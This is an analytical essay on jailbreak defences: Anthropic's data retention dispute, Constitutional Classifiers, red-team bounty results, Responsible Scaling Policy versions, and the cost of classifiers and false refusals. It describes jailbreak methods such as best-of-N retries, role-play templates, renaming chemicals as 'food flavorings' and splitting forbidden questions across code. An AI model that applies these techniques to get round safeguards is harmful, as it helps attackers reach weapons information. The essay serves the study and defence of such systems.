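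Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as one reason for retaining data. In this technique, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping that one will work. If each variation independently has a 1 in 200 chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that checks each request but keeps no record of it cannot detect that the same person has already tried 299 times.

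In a risk report that August, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". But it called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. This is strong evidence that customers had not asked for the rule, even though a company may like to be seen making a sacrifice.

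The prediction was correct. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that businesses complained Anthropic's data retention rule made it difficult to use the models with sensitive information. On 19 August OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company said customers had told it "loud and clear" that they needed predictability about how it would protect their content. It also previewed its own system for finding patterns across requests, which would tell OpenAI the type of suspicious activity without showing its staff the conversations.

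Anthropic announced a similar compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. The customer keeps the conversations in its own cloud storage and can hold the encryption keys. Automated software scans them for patterns of misuse and sends the customer's security staff a report when it finds one. The report gives the category of harm and identifies the relevant conversations without reproducing them. The staff read the conversations and have seven days to respond, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot read the conversations.

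More than 100 customers helped to develop the system. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* presents them as wanting both privacy and protection. In this account, businesses generally understood why Anthropic wanted to keep data, and they sought help with monitoring AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). But letting another company hold their data meant notifying their own customers and changing contracts, and some had legal duties that restricted who could read it.

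Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that customers objected only to who did the review. That may be true of the customers who took part, but the article notes that they were a self-selected group of large buyers, and a business that disliked monitoring altogether was unlikely to spend hours helping to design it.

Most of the endorsements Anthropic published are about control of data. Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, said the bank had received "exactly what we asked for", meaning it would keep the logs under its own encryption keys while Anthropic did the detection. Omar Santos, an engineer at the technology company Cisco, gave more weight to the monitoring. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* quotes him as valuing control of data along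 with the safety mechanisms that advanced models require.

Customers' choices in the meantime are better evidence of their priorities than the endorsements. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. It still screened their individual requests, but for weeks or months it suspended their longer-term monitoring, which it had called essential in August. Customers could have stayed under the June rule if detecting misuse was their priority. Those who took the exemption cared more about controlling their data or were legally required to control it.

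Anthropic also made the concession to the customers with the most bargaining power. Businesses provide most of its revenue, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The June rule still applied to subscribers without business accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, so no price shows how much customers value the monitoring. Customers do pay their cloud provider for storage, although Anthropic expects the sums to be "immaterial", according to Metz's Bloomberg article *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. They may spend more on staff to investigate alerts, a job that Anthropic's own reviewers did under the June rule. Businesses therefore now pay part of the cost of catching people who jailbreak Claude. They took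 on this cost in exchange for keeping their data, after Anthropic had made monitoring a condition of using the models.

The arrangement works better for some threats than others. A bank will want to immediately stop a thief who is using its stolen password. It may be slower to act if the alert concerns a valuable client who has been asking the bank's chatbot about pathogens, and Anthropic cannot read the conversation to judge for itself.

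### When customers are also potential victims

Customers' interests come closest to the public's when the danger is a cyberattack. In September 2026 Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A large bank could easily be the next target, so it has a selfish reason to want Anthropic to stop misuse on every account, not only its own.

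One bank can't do much about this alone, since stricter monitoring of its own account won't stop an attacker who uses a different one. Several banks together have more influence. The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Its president, Scott DePasquale, said that eight members had defined what it would take to run the most capable models inside a bank of that size. But the conditions he listed covered who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look. They all protect the banks' own information, and none requires Anthropic to be better at stopping attackers elsewhere.

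Customers can also put pressure on developers through the security questionnaires that large buyers usually send their suppliers. A developer that wants the contract has to answer. But if the buyer asks whether the developer tests its models for jailbreaks, the developer can truthfully say yes after a week of testing or after a year. The questionnaire may therefore set a minimum standard without rewarding developers who go far beyond it.

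Insurers could ask more searching questions, since they stand to lose money if the answers are wrong. But they would care mainly about claims they might have to pay. An insurer might well worry about a legal dispute over a one-dollar car. It has less reason to worry about a biological attack, because victims would find it very hard to prove which company's chatbot had helped the attacker, and their losses would far exceed the limits of an ordinary policy.

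To some extent, customers pay for jailbreak robustness by accident when they buy protection against prompt injection, as happened with OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. But a filter that checks documents for hidden instructions can treat any order addressed to a chatbot as suspicious, because a document such as a bank's help page should not contain one. The filter loses this advantage against jailbreaks, because a user's message normally consists of requests and instructions, and a harmful one may look much like the rest.

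The MLCommons results support the same conclusion. Jailbreaks that directly told the model to override its rules, the type most like a typical prompt injection, were among the least successful, producing unsafe answers 12% to 15% of the time. Those that used role-play or a ready-made template succeeded 35.7% of the time, and those that wrapped the request in a structured format succeeded 32.8% of the time. On these eight models, at least, a filter that detected only attempts to override instructions would have missed many of the most effective jailbreaks.

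A perfect filter on a bank's website would solve the bank's own problem but do little to prevent an attack with a weapon. Someone who wants help with one can subscribe to a general chatbot or look for another product built on the same model, and he only needs to find one that is badly protected.

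## Why did Anthropic build classifiers against weapons misuse?

A general chatbot's only defences against someone who wants help with a weapon are those its developer chose to build. Anthropic's include Constitutional Classifiers, which target chemical and biological weapons. No other jailbreak defence has such a full public history. Anthropic published the policy that called for the classifiers, an early plan, test results and a long argument that they were good enough. The employee who led the latest rewrite of the policy has also explained what he thinks it achieved.

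### A promise about future models

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, when language models were "essentially chat interfaces", as Anthropic (2026) put it. Under the policy, Anthropic committed to putting stronger safeguards in place before releasing any future model capable enough to pose a particular danger. The framework came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, worked with METR on the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic.

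Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. Its weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed that threshold unless it could show that the model fell well short.

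Such a model had to meet two standards, together called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The security standard covered theft of the model's weights. The deployment standard covered misuse by people with ordinary access, and required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company claimed to meet the deployment standard's seven criteria.

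| Criterion | What Anthropic had to do | What it reported in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Work out how someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe | Consulted outside experts, but kept the details private |
| Defence in depth | Build several layers, so that one can catch what another misses | Refusal training, classifiers and later checks for jailbreaks |
| Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently | Bounties, a public contest and tests before launch |
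| Rapid remediation | Find and fix jailbreaks promptly | Could often adjust the classifiers within 1 to 10 days |
| Monitoring | Decide in advance what evidence would show that the defences work | Listed warning signs and promised a review at least once a year |
| Trusted users | Set rules for giving some users fewer restrictions | Vetted these users by hand |
| Third-party environments | Meet the same criteria when partners run the model | Documented this internally |

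If Anthropic could not meet the standard, it had to find an interim measure that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers or switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects. If that failed too, it had to withdraw the model.

The standard contained no numbers, however. Anthropic saw no sound way to quantify the risk, so it interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone acquire such a weapon and to put significant obstacles in the way. It conceded that the standard could also be read as requiring protection against unlikely routes, or perfect protection against the likely ones, but rejected those readings, partly because of their cost. Anthropic wrote the standard and chose one of the less demanding readings. Under the policy, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, also decided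 whether the company had met the standard.

Even that reading required much more than any company had achieved in 2023, when almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected that an attacker without expertise would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, so it focused on universal jailbreaks that left the model's answers detailed and accurate. It predicted that one would be publicly available on at most 10–20% of days, and did not promise to eliminate them. Its protection was weaker against attackers who needed only a little help.

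### From written rules to a blocked answer

Anthropic starts from a list of rules, called a constitution, that describes what the classifiers should allow and block. The rules permit a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. Examples of what to allow are important because a filter trained only on forbidden subjects would tend to block anything similar.

Claude then uses the rules to write many imaginary requests and answers, both harmless and harmful. Anthropic translates some into other languages and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise disguised forbidden requests. It adds harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false positives. It uses all this to train one classifier for requests and another for answers.

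If someone hides a question about a nerve agent inside a story, the request classifier may miss it and the main model may start to answer. But the answer is only useful to the attacker if it contains real chemistry, so the answer classifier is more likely to detect the problem. In a plan from October 2024, Anthropic described a classifier that would update its score as the model produced each piece of text. The system could then stop a dangerous answer partway through, and users would not have to wait for a check on the finished answer.

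When someone finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic can use a language model to write many variations of it and retrain the classifiers on them. To test this, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, divided them by date, and trained a classifier on variations of the older half. The success rate of attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took an hour or two, although installing it in Anthropic's products could take days. Redwood Research used a similar cycle of attack and retraining on its injury stories in 2022.

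### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic ran its first large trial with HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No one earned the $15,000 reward, which required getting answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single method. But Anthropic thought this prototype might be impractical to deploy, so the trial did not show that it had a defence it could use in a product.

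Anthropic then tested a version that needed less computing power on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, including many of the most effective known attacks and some designed to get past classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They moderately increased computing use and caused few extra refusals. However, the researchers had prepared the attempts in advance, whereas a human attacker can see what fails and try something else.

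For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours. The defence held for the first five days, but in the last two, four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

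Four successes among 339 people may make the classifiers look more robust than they were. Anthropic estimates that the four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. The average participant spent only about 11 hours, so no more than a third can have spent 33. Most of the others stopped after fewer hours than any of the four needed. The same caution applies to the first trial, where participants averaged about 16 hours.

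In other ways the contest made attacks easier. Attackers could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a real weapon would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use it could have investigated people who repeatedly set them off and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

Even when a jailbreak succeeded, the attackers' answers to seven of the eight questions contained fewer useful details on average than those of a model without safeguards. However, participants had little reason to improve an answer once it passed. Those who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last. If every further question took three hours, an attacker who needed another 40 answers would take 120 hours to get them. The loss of detail is less reassuring now, because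 Anthropic later studied 28 jailbreaks and found that they reduced the performance of its stronger models much less than that of weaker ones.

### Claude Opus 4 gets a smaller classifier

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 with the launch of Claude Opus 4. It could no longer make a good case that the model was unable to give a novice significant help with a weapon, though it had not established that the model could. Nine months later, after supporting an extensive laboratory trial, Anthropic still described the evidence on biological risk as ambiguous. The policy therefore committed it to paying for a defence against a danger it could not demonstrate, which would have been difficult to justify on commercial grounds.

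The classifiers that Anthropic put into its products were smaller than the ones that hundreds of people had attacked, and Anthropic had aimed for fewer false positives, so it warned that they might be less robust than the earlier results implied. In new automated tests, they blocked 99.7% of attempts to apply known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a collection of strong attacks from the earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the old prototype. Anthropic already knew about these attacks, which made them easier to block than new ones. Human testers found several working jailbreaks before launch. Anthropic said that it had effective remedies for all of them, and that the answers they produced were mostly much worse than those of an unguarded model.

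Anthropic also kept paying bounties of $1,500 to $26,000 for jailbreaks. If a skilled attacker took 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak, the top reward would pay $520 an hour. The company planned to watch black markets in case jailbreaks sold for more there.

Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect in the month of the launch, changed the other half of ASL-3, the security standard. It excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that the standard had to stop, while the previous wording had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and Karnofsky later wrote that stopping technically skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic was evidently able to rewrite a requirement that it found too hard, but it left the deployment standard, which covers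 jailbreaks, unchanged.

### Karnofsky's account

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say that Karnofsky led its development. He gave his own account the day the policy was released.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models are more robust to jailbreaks, on the subjects the classifiers cover, than they would have been without something very much like the RSP. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy pressured the company to resist jailbreaks, but he attributes a lot of the effect to coordination among people who weren't researchers.

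Karnofsky lists six kinds of work needed to take a classifier from a research paper to a product. Engineers have to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, make those systems run smoothly and cheaply without weakening the protection too much, and update them as the classifiers change. Other employees respond to customers whose harmless requests are blocked and decide who should get an exemption. Because other companies offer Claude on their platforms, someone also has to make sure those companies apply the same rules and run the same classifiers.

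These jobs belong to different departments, whose staff have other priorities and disagree about what is dangerous. An engineer might reasonably postpone an update to finish a new feature, or a salesperson might press for a generous exemption to keep an important client. An attacker may need only one such weakness, so moderate enthusiasm in every department could still produce a weak defence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the six jobs has an 80% chance of going well, independently of the others. The chance that all six go well is then only 26%. If a shared goal raises the figure for each job to 95%, the chance that all six go well rises to 74%.

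Because the policy was written down, people did not have to settle the argument about danger each time. Everyone knew that the company had publicly promised to resist jailbreaks and that its leaders supported the goal. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions that might affect that goal and met regularly with staff from many departments. The safeguards report also helped. Karnofsky recalls that when someone proposed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

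Karnofsky thinks that this kind of friction mattered more than the threat of a delayed launch, and that it worked because the goal was difficult but achievable. The next level, ASL-4, was much less clearly defined, but people generally expected it to require protecting the model's weights against state-backed attackers, and perhaps similar resistance to jailbreaks. He saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development or something almost as drastic. He saw enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models had not reached the relevant thresholds, rather than urgency to meet the standard, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

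### How reliable is his account?

Karnofsky has several reasons to want the policy to look successful. He helped develop the idea, works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He was also writing on a day when he expected criticism for weakening the policy, which made a past success useful to cite. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted the policy, so he did not see everything from the start, and his explanation of why researchers worked on classifiers describes other people's motives.

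But parts of the account don't help his case. He is unsure whether jailbreak robustness on these subjects deserved so much effort, and wonders whether moderate robustness on a wider range of subjects might have been better. He also doesn't place novices with chemical or biological weapons among the very worst dangers from AI. And he credits the success to the old policy, which he was replacing with one that critics considered weaker.

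Older documents support him. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it was already developing classifiers as part of its planned ASL-3 safeguards. In February 2025, it hoped the classifiers would reduce the jailbreaking risk enough for it to release models beyond the policy's weapons threshold. Three months later, it argued, criterion by criterion, that it had met the standard. Anthropic wrote all of these documents, so they are not independent evidence. But it wrote them before any dispute about version 3.0, and they all describe the same purpose for the classifiers.

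Together they make a strong case that Anthropic built these classifiers to comply with its policy, but they can't establish what it would have done without the policy. It would probably have had some filter, since the researchers who published the 2023 automated attack thought they had noticed one on Claude's public site before the policy existed. Karnofsky claims only that the defence would have been weaker. That is plausible, because a filter that stops casual misuse requires much less testing and coordination than one that must withstand 50 hours of work by a skilled attacker.

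### Other reasons Anthropic might have had

Anthropic may have wanted to sell itself as the careful AI company. When it announced the ASL-3 protections, it also gave a business reason of sorts, that adopting the higher standard early "simplifies model releases". Otherwise it might have had to prove before each launch that the new model was not dangerous enough to need the protections, and risk a delay if it couldn't. But it faced that risk only because its own policy required the proof, and a company without such a policy could have released the model straight away.

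The classifiers would also be an odd thing to sell to most businesses, which gain little from them directly, and some scientists may have to ask for an exemption. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic admits that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

A general reputation for care could attract customers who never look at the details. That motive is hard to rule out, and it may have helped the safety staff get what they wanted. But most customers can't measure jailbreak robustness, so a company that only wanted the reputation could have published the impressive February 2025 results and added very little protection to its products. Anthropic weakened the system before launch by making the classifiers smaller, but it also took on the ongoing work of running them, fixing them and explaining them to customers.

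Reputation also matters for hiring and keeping staff. Some researchers may have joined Anthropic because they took its policy seriously, and openly ignoring it could have driven them away. Following the policy to keep them was good business, but only because they cared about safety, so this is another way safety staff influenced the company.

Governments may also have put pressure on Anthropic. Anthropic says the policy helps satisfy voluntary commitments it made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024, and that the policy drew on proposals from Britain, the European Union and the United States. The White House commitments preceded the first version of the policy by two months. Anthropic also hoped that regulators would learn from the policy, and a company can benefit if new rules resemble what it already does.

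Anticipated regulation may help explain why Anthropic wrote a policy, but it explains the strength of the classifiers less convincingly. Anthropic lists laws in California and New York, and a code of practice in the European Union, as examples of governments starting to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A company could publish such a framework and promise a much weaker filter than Anthropic's. Williams and Freund regard frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for these rules, so at least some of the influence went from the company to governments.

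Anthropic also uses classifiers to protect itself. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect this. It has a commercial reason to do so, since it would lose sales to the copy. There is also a safety argument, because the copy would not have Claude's safeguards.

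The threat of rivals copying its models is a weak explanation for Anthropic's weapons classifiers. A classifier that recognises instructions for making a nerve agent won't detect a rival collecting thousands of ordinary answers about programming. Detecting that usually requires looking for patterns across many requests and accounts. The two defences could still share engineers and some of the systems that process customers' requests, so defending against copying may make it cheaper for Anthropic to keep screening for weapons. But that doesn't explain why the company began with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

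### What survived in version 3.0

Many people understood Anthropic's old policy as a promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic promises to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also drops the commitment to pause if the company can't make its models safe enough. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

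In place of the old commitments, Anthropic promises to assess the risks from its models publicly every three to six months. It also promises to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals, and to grade its own progress towards them. One of the first goals was to develop a way of red-teaming its systems, probably with a lot of automation, that finds more vulnerabilities than the hundreds of people in its bounty programme do together.

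Anthropic still says that it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", whatever other companies do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains the same commitment. The commitment was much easier to keep than it had been to make in 2023, because by then the classifiers existed and Anthropic considered the cost of the ASL-3 safeguards reasonable.

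The commitment is imprecise. The "initial" classifiers could mean the prototype that survived the first bounty or the smaller ones that Anthropic put into its products, and these may have differed considerably in robustness. Attackers also improve, so a classifier as good as the one from 2025 may be easier to beat in 2027. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will keep meeting its broader recommendation for the industry, which includes making a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably get around a developer's safeguards. The policy's thresholds no longer include radiological and nuclear weapons, and Williams and Freund could find no explanation for their removal.

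The consequences if Anthropic fails are also less clear. Version 2.2 required it to withdraw a model it could not adequately protect. Williams and Freund are unsure whether the company would now pause even if it couldn't meet its remaining unconditional commitments. They also worry that Anthropic largely assesses its own work, since outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to provide enough pressure. If he is right that the threat of a delayed launch was never the main reason the old policy worked, the classifiers should remain strong without that threat.

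The 2026 dispute over data retention provides some early evidence. Another goal on the first roadmap was an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic announced on 2 April that it had finished the report, about two months before it introduced its retention rule. The report probably contributed to the rule. If it did, the new policy could still lead the company to do something its customers disliked.

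When Anthropic later relaxed the rule, it suspended longer-term monitoring of some customers but kept screening their individual requests with classifiers. It had promised classifiers in writing, in the policy's list of ASL-3 protections, but the policy does not mention monitoring across requests. That list is not exhaustive, however, and even before June Anthropic did not do such monitoring for customers whose data it did not keep.

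## What do jailbreak defences cost, and who bears the cost?

By promising to keep its classifiers, Anthropic committed itself to paying for extra computing and continuing to annoy some customers. The version it tested on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks needed 23.7% more computing than Claude alone and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. At those rates, a company that spent $100 million on answering users would have spent another $23.7 million on checking the conversations and refused 3,800 more harmless requests in every million.

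Those figures are for a research system, not the smaller classifiers Anthropic put into its products in May 2025. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much cheaper design, Constitutional Classifiers++.

### How the new design saves computing

The older system had one classifier for requests and another that read only the answers, and attackers learned to exploit this separation. Some told Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless on its own. Others scattered the pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and told Claude to put them back together. These tricks also made Claude less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. But Anthropic took the difference between those two results as a sign that attackers could find tricks that weakened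 the model less.

Anthropic's researchers first replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the request while Claude is still writing. It was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run than the two it replaced, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

A smaller classifier, which costs about a third as much to run, checks all traffic first and passes the most suspicious tenth to the large classifier. For every dollar the large classifier would cost if it checked every request, this arrangement spends about 33 cents on the small one and 10 cents on the large one. The small classifier can be overcautious because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. With newer underlying models and better engineering, the whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier.

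The largest saving came from reusing calculations Claude had already made. As a language model writes, it calculates many intermediate values, called activations, and normally discards them. A linear probe multiplies these values by fixed weights and adds the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. Anthropic estimates that a probe on a medium-sized Google model needs about 377,000 calculations per token (a short piece of text). Even a small separate model needs about 8 billion per token.

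In the final design, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores. The researchers found that the scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, so the probe and classifier are probably less likely to miss the same attacks.

The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

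| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of real requests refused | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests. But its researchers' rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073%, and compared with that version, the final design cut refusals by about a third. Both intermediate systems refused fewer requests. The 0.05% comes from running the final system in the background on a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of the requests it flagged may have been harmful.

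Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design. The one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find, and nobody got all eight questions answered in enough detail. That is a good result, but a single discovery is limited evidence. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four on average, and would have found one or none roughly 12% of the time by luck alone. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined. Testers found eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between campaigns. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

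### Five per cent of what?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that classifiers make up close to 5% of total inference costs in some models, and that this cut into the company's margins. That month, Anthropic announced that the new design would add about 1% to computing costs on Claude Opus 4's traffic, while the figure in the table above is 3.5%.

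These percentages measure different things. Amodei's 5% is a share of the total bill, including classifiers, so the classifiers add about 5.3% to the cost of the model. Measured the same way, the original 23.7% overhead would be 19.2% of the bill. The 3.5% is a share of the older classifiers' cost. If those added 23.7%, the new ones would add about 0.8%, which is close to "roughly 1%".

That still leaves a gap between 5% and 1%. Some of Anthropic's models may have been running an earlier design in January, such as the small-then-large arrangement, which would have added about 6.6% by the same arithmetic. A classifier also makes up a larger share of the total cost when the model it guards is cheap to run, which Opus 4 was not.

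Anthropic's application to sell shares to the public, filed in October 2026, provides figures that put an upper limit on the sums. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. That covers training new models as well as serving customers, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains. If all of it had gone on serving customers, classifiers would have cost less than $450 million in those six months at 5% of the bill, or about $90 million at 1%. The true figures must be well below that. Still, a cost near the higher limit would have been significant compared with Anthropic's operating loss of $693 million for the period.

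Amodei's remark also makes his company look principled, but Anthropic took a different tone with investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety.

### Would a competitor drop its classifiers?

Amodei worries about what he calls a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Some other AI companies use classifiers, he writes, but not all do, and nothing requires a company to keep them.

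He gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Companies A and B each spend about $2 billion a year on inference and make $500 million in profit when both have classifiers. If only one company drops its classifiers, it gains the full saving, and the other loses half that amount as customers leave for lower prices. If both drop them, price competition passes the whole saving on to customers. Either way, a company without classifiers expects to lose $30 million a year to scandals and lawsuits.

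| Choice | Profits of A and B if classifiers cost $100 million (5%) | Profits of A and B if classifiers cost $20 million (1%) | Expected harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep classifiers | $500m and $500m | $500m and $500m | None |
| Only A drops them | $570m and $450m | $490m and $490m | $800m |
| Only B drops them | $450m and $570m | $490m and $490m | $800m |
| Both drop them | $470m and $470m | $470m and $470m | $1,000m |

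At the higher cost, A makes more money by dropping its classifiers, whatever B does. It makes $570 million instead of $500 million if B keeps its classifiers, and $470 million instead of $450 million if B drops them. B faces the same choice, so both drop them, and each makes $30 million less than if both had kept them. Outsiders lose far more, and most of that harm comes as soon as one company drops its classifiers, because attackers can use that company's model.

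At the lower cost, a company has no financial reason to drop its classifiers, because it would save $20 million but expect to lose $30 million to scandals and lawsuits. This conclusion depends entirely on the $30 million, which is an invented figure. A company that expected to lose only $5 million would still gain by dropping its classifiers. Cheaper classifiers don't remove the temptation by themselves, but they make the savings small enough that a modest fine or a few lost contracts could outweigh them.

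The table also leaves out false positives. A company that drops its classifiers can win back customers who were tired of having harmless requests refused. In the example, if those customers were worth more than $10 million a year, dropping classifiers alone would be profitable again even at 1%.

If companies could keep the savings instead of passing them on, both would make more money by dropping their classifiers and only outsiders would be harmed, so the companies would face no dilemma. Amodei also describes the problem as a negative externality, which fits whether companies keep the savings or pass them on.

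He suggests that companies might share ways of making classifiers more efficient, and Anthropic has published enough about its new design for competitors to copy the main ideas. Those competitors could run probes on their own models, but a bank that rents a model through the developer's interface usually could not, because it has no access to the activations. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures.

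### How much would robustness have to earn?

A company that cared only about profit would keep its classifiers if they brought in enough business. Suppose it spends *I* on inference without classifiers, which add a fraction *c* to that cost. It keeps a fraction *m* of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, before paying for classifiers. False positives drive away a fraction *f* of its revenue, *R*. If robustness attracts extra revenue *X*, the company gains *mX* in profit, pays *cI* for computing and loses *mfR* on the customers who left. It breaks even when

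*X* = *cI*/*m* + *fR*

This example assumes inference spending of $10 billion a year, a 50% margin and no lost customers. The first two figures are illustrative because Anthropic has published neither.

| Overhead | Extra revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| 23.7% (original research system) | $4.74 billion |
| 5.3% (Amodei's figure, converted) | $1.05 billion |
| 1% (new design on Opus 4 traffic) | $0.2 billion |

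Hindustan Times reports that about 250 of Anthropic's customers spend $10 million a year or more. Robustness would have had to attract 474 new customers spending $10 million each to cover the original overhead, but only 20 to cover an overhead of 1%. Hundreds of large businesses seem unlikely to choose a model because it resists questions about nerve agents, but 20 conceivably might, especially if some of them take the classifiers as a sign of a careful supplier.

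False positives can easily cost a company more than the computing needed to run a defence. If the company's revenue is $30 billion and refusals of harmless requests drive away 1% of it, the company loses $300 million in revenue, which is more than the extra computing would cost at 1% overhead.

Once the computing for a defence is cheap, the commercial case for it depends mostly on which users it blocks and how they respond. A company can't tell from the refusal rate how much revenue it is losing. A programmer who gets one pointless refusal a year probably won't mind, but a drug company whose scientists get one every morning may take its whole contract elsewhere, even though its requests hardly affect the average.

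### Blocked answers in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with classifiers that covered much more than weapons. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It admitted it had set them cautiously and they would catch some harmless requests.

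The 5% is not comparable with the 0.05% for the new classifiers, because it counts sessions, which can contain many requests, and includes requests that Anthropic was right to block. If each session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering the safeguards, 5% of sessions would mean about 0.26% of requests. But an average is a poor guide to a biologist's experience, since Anthropic had arranged for Opus 4.8 to answer *most* requests about biology and chemistry.

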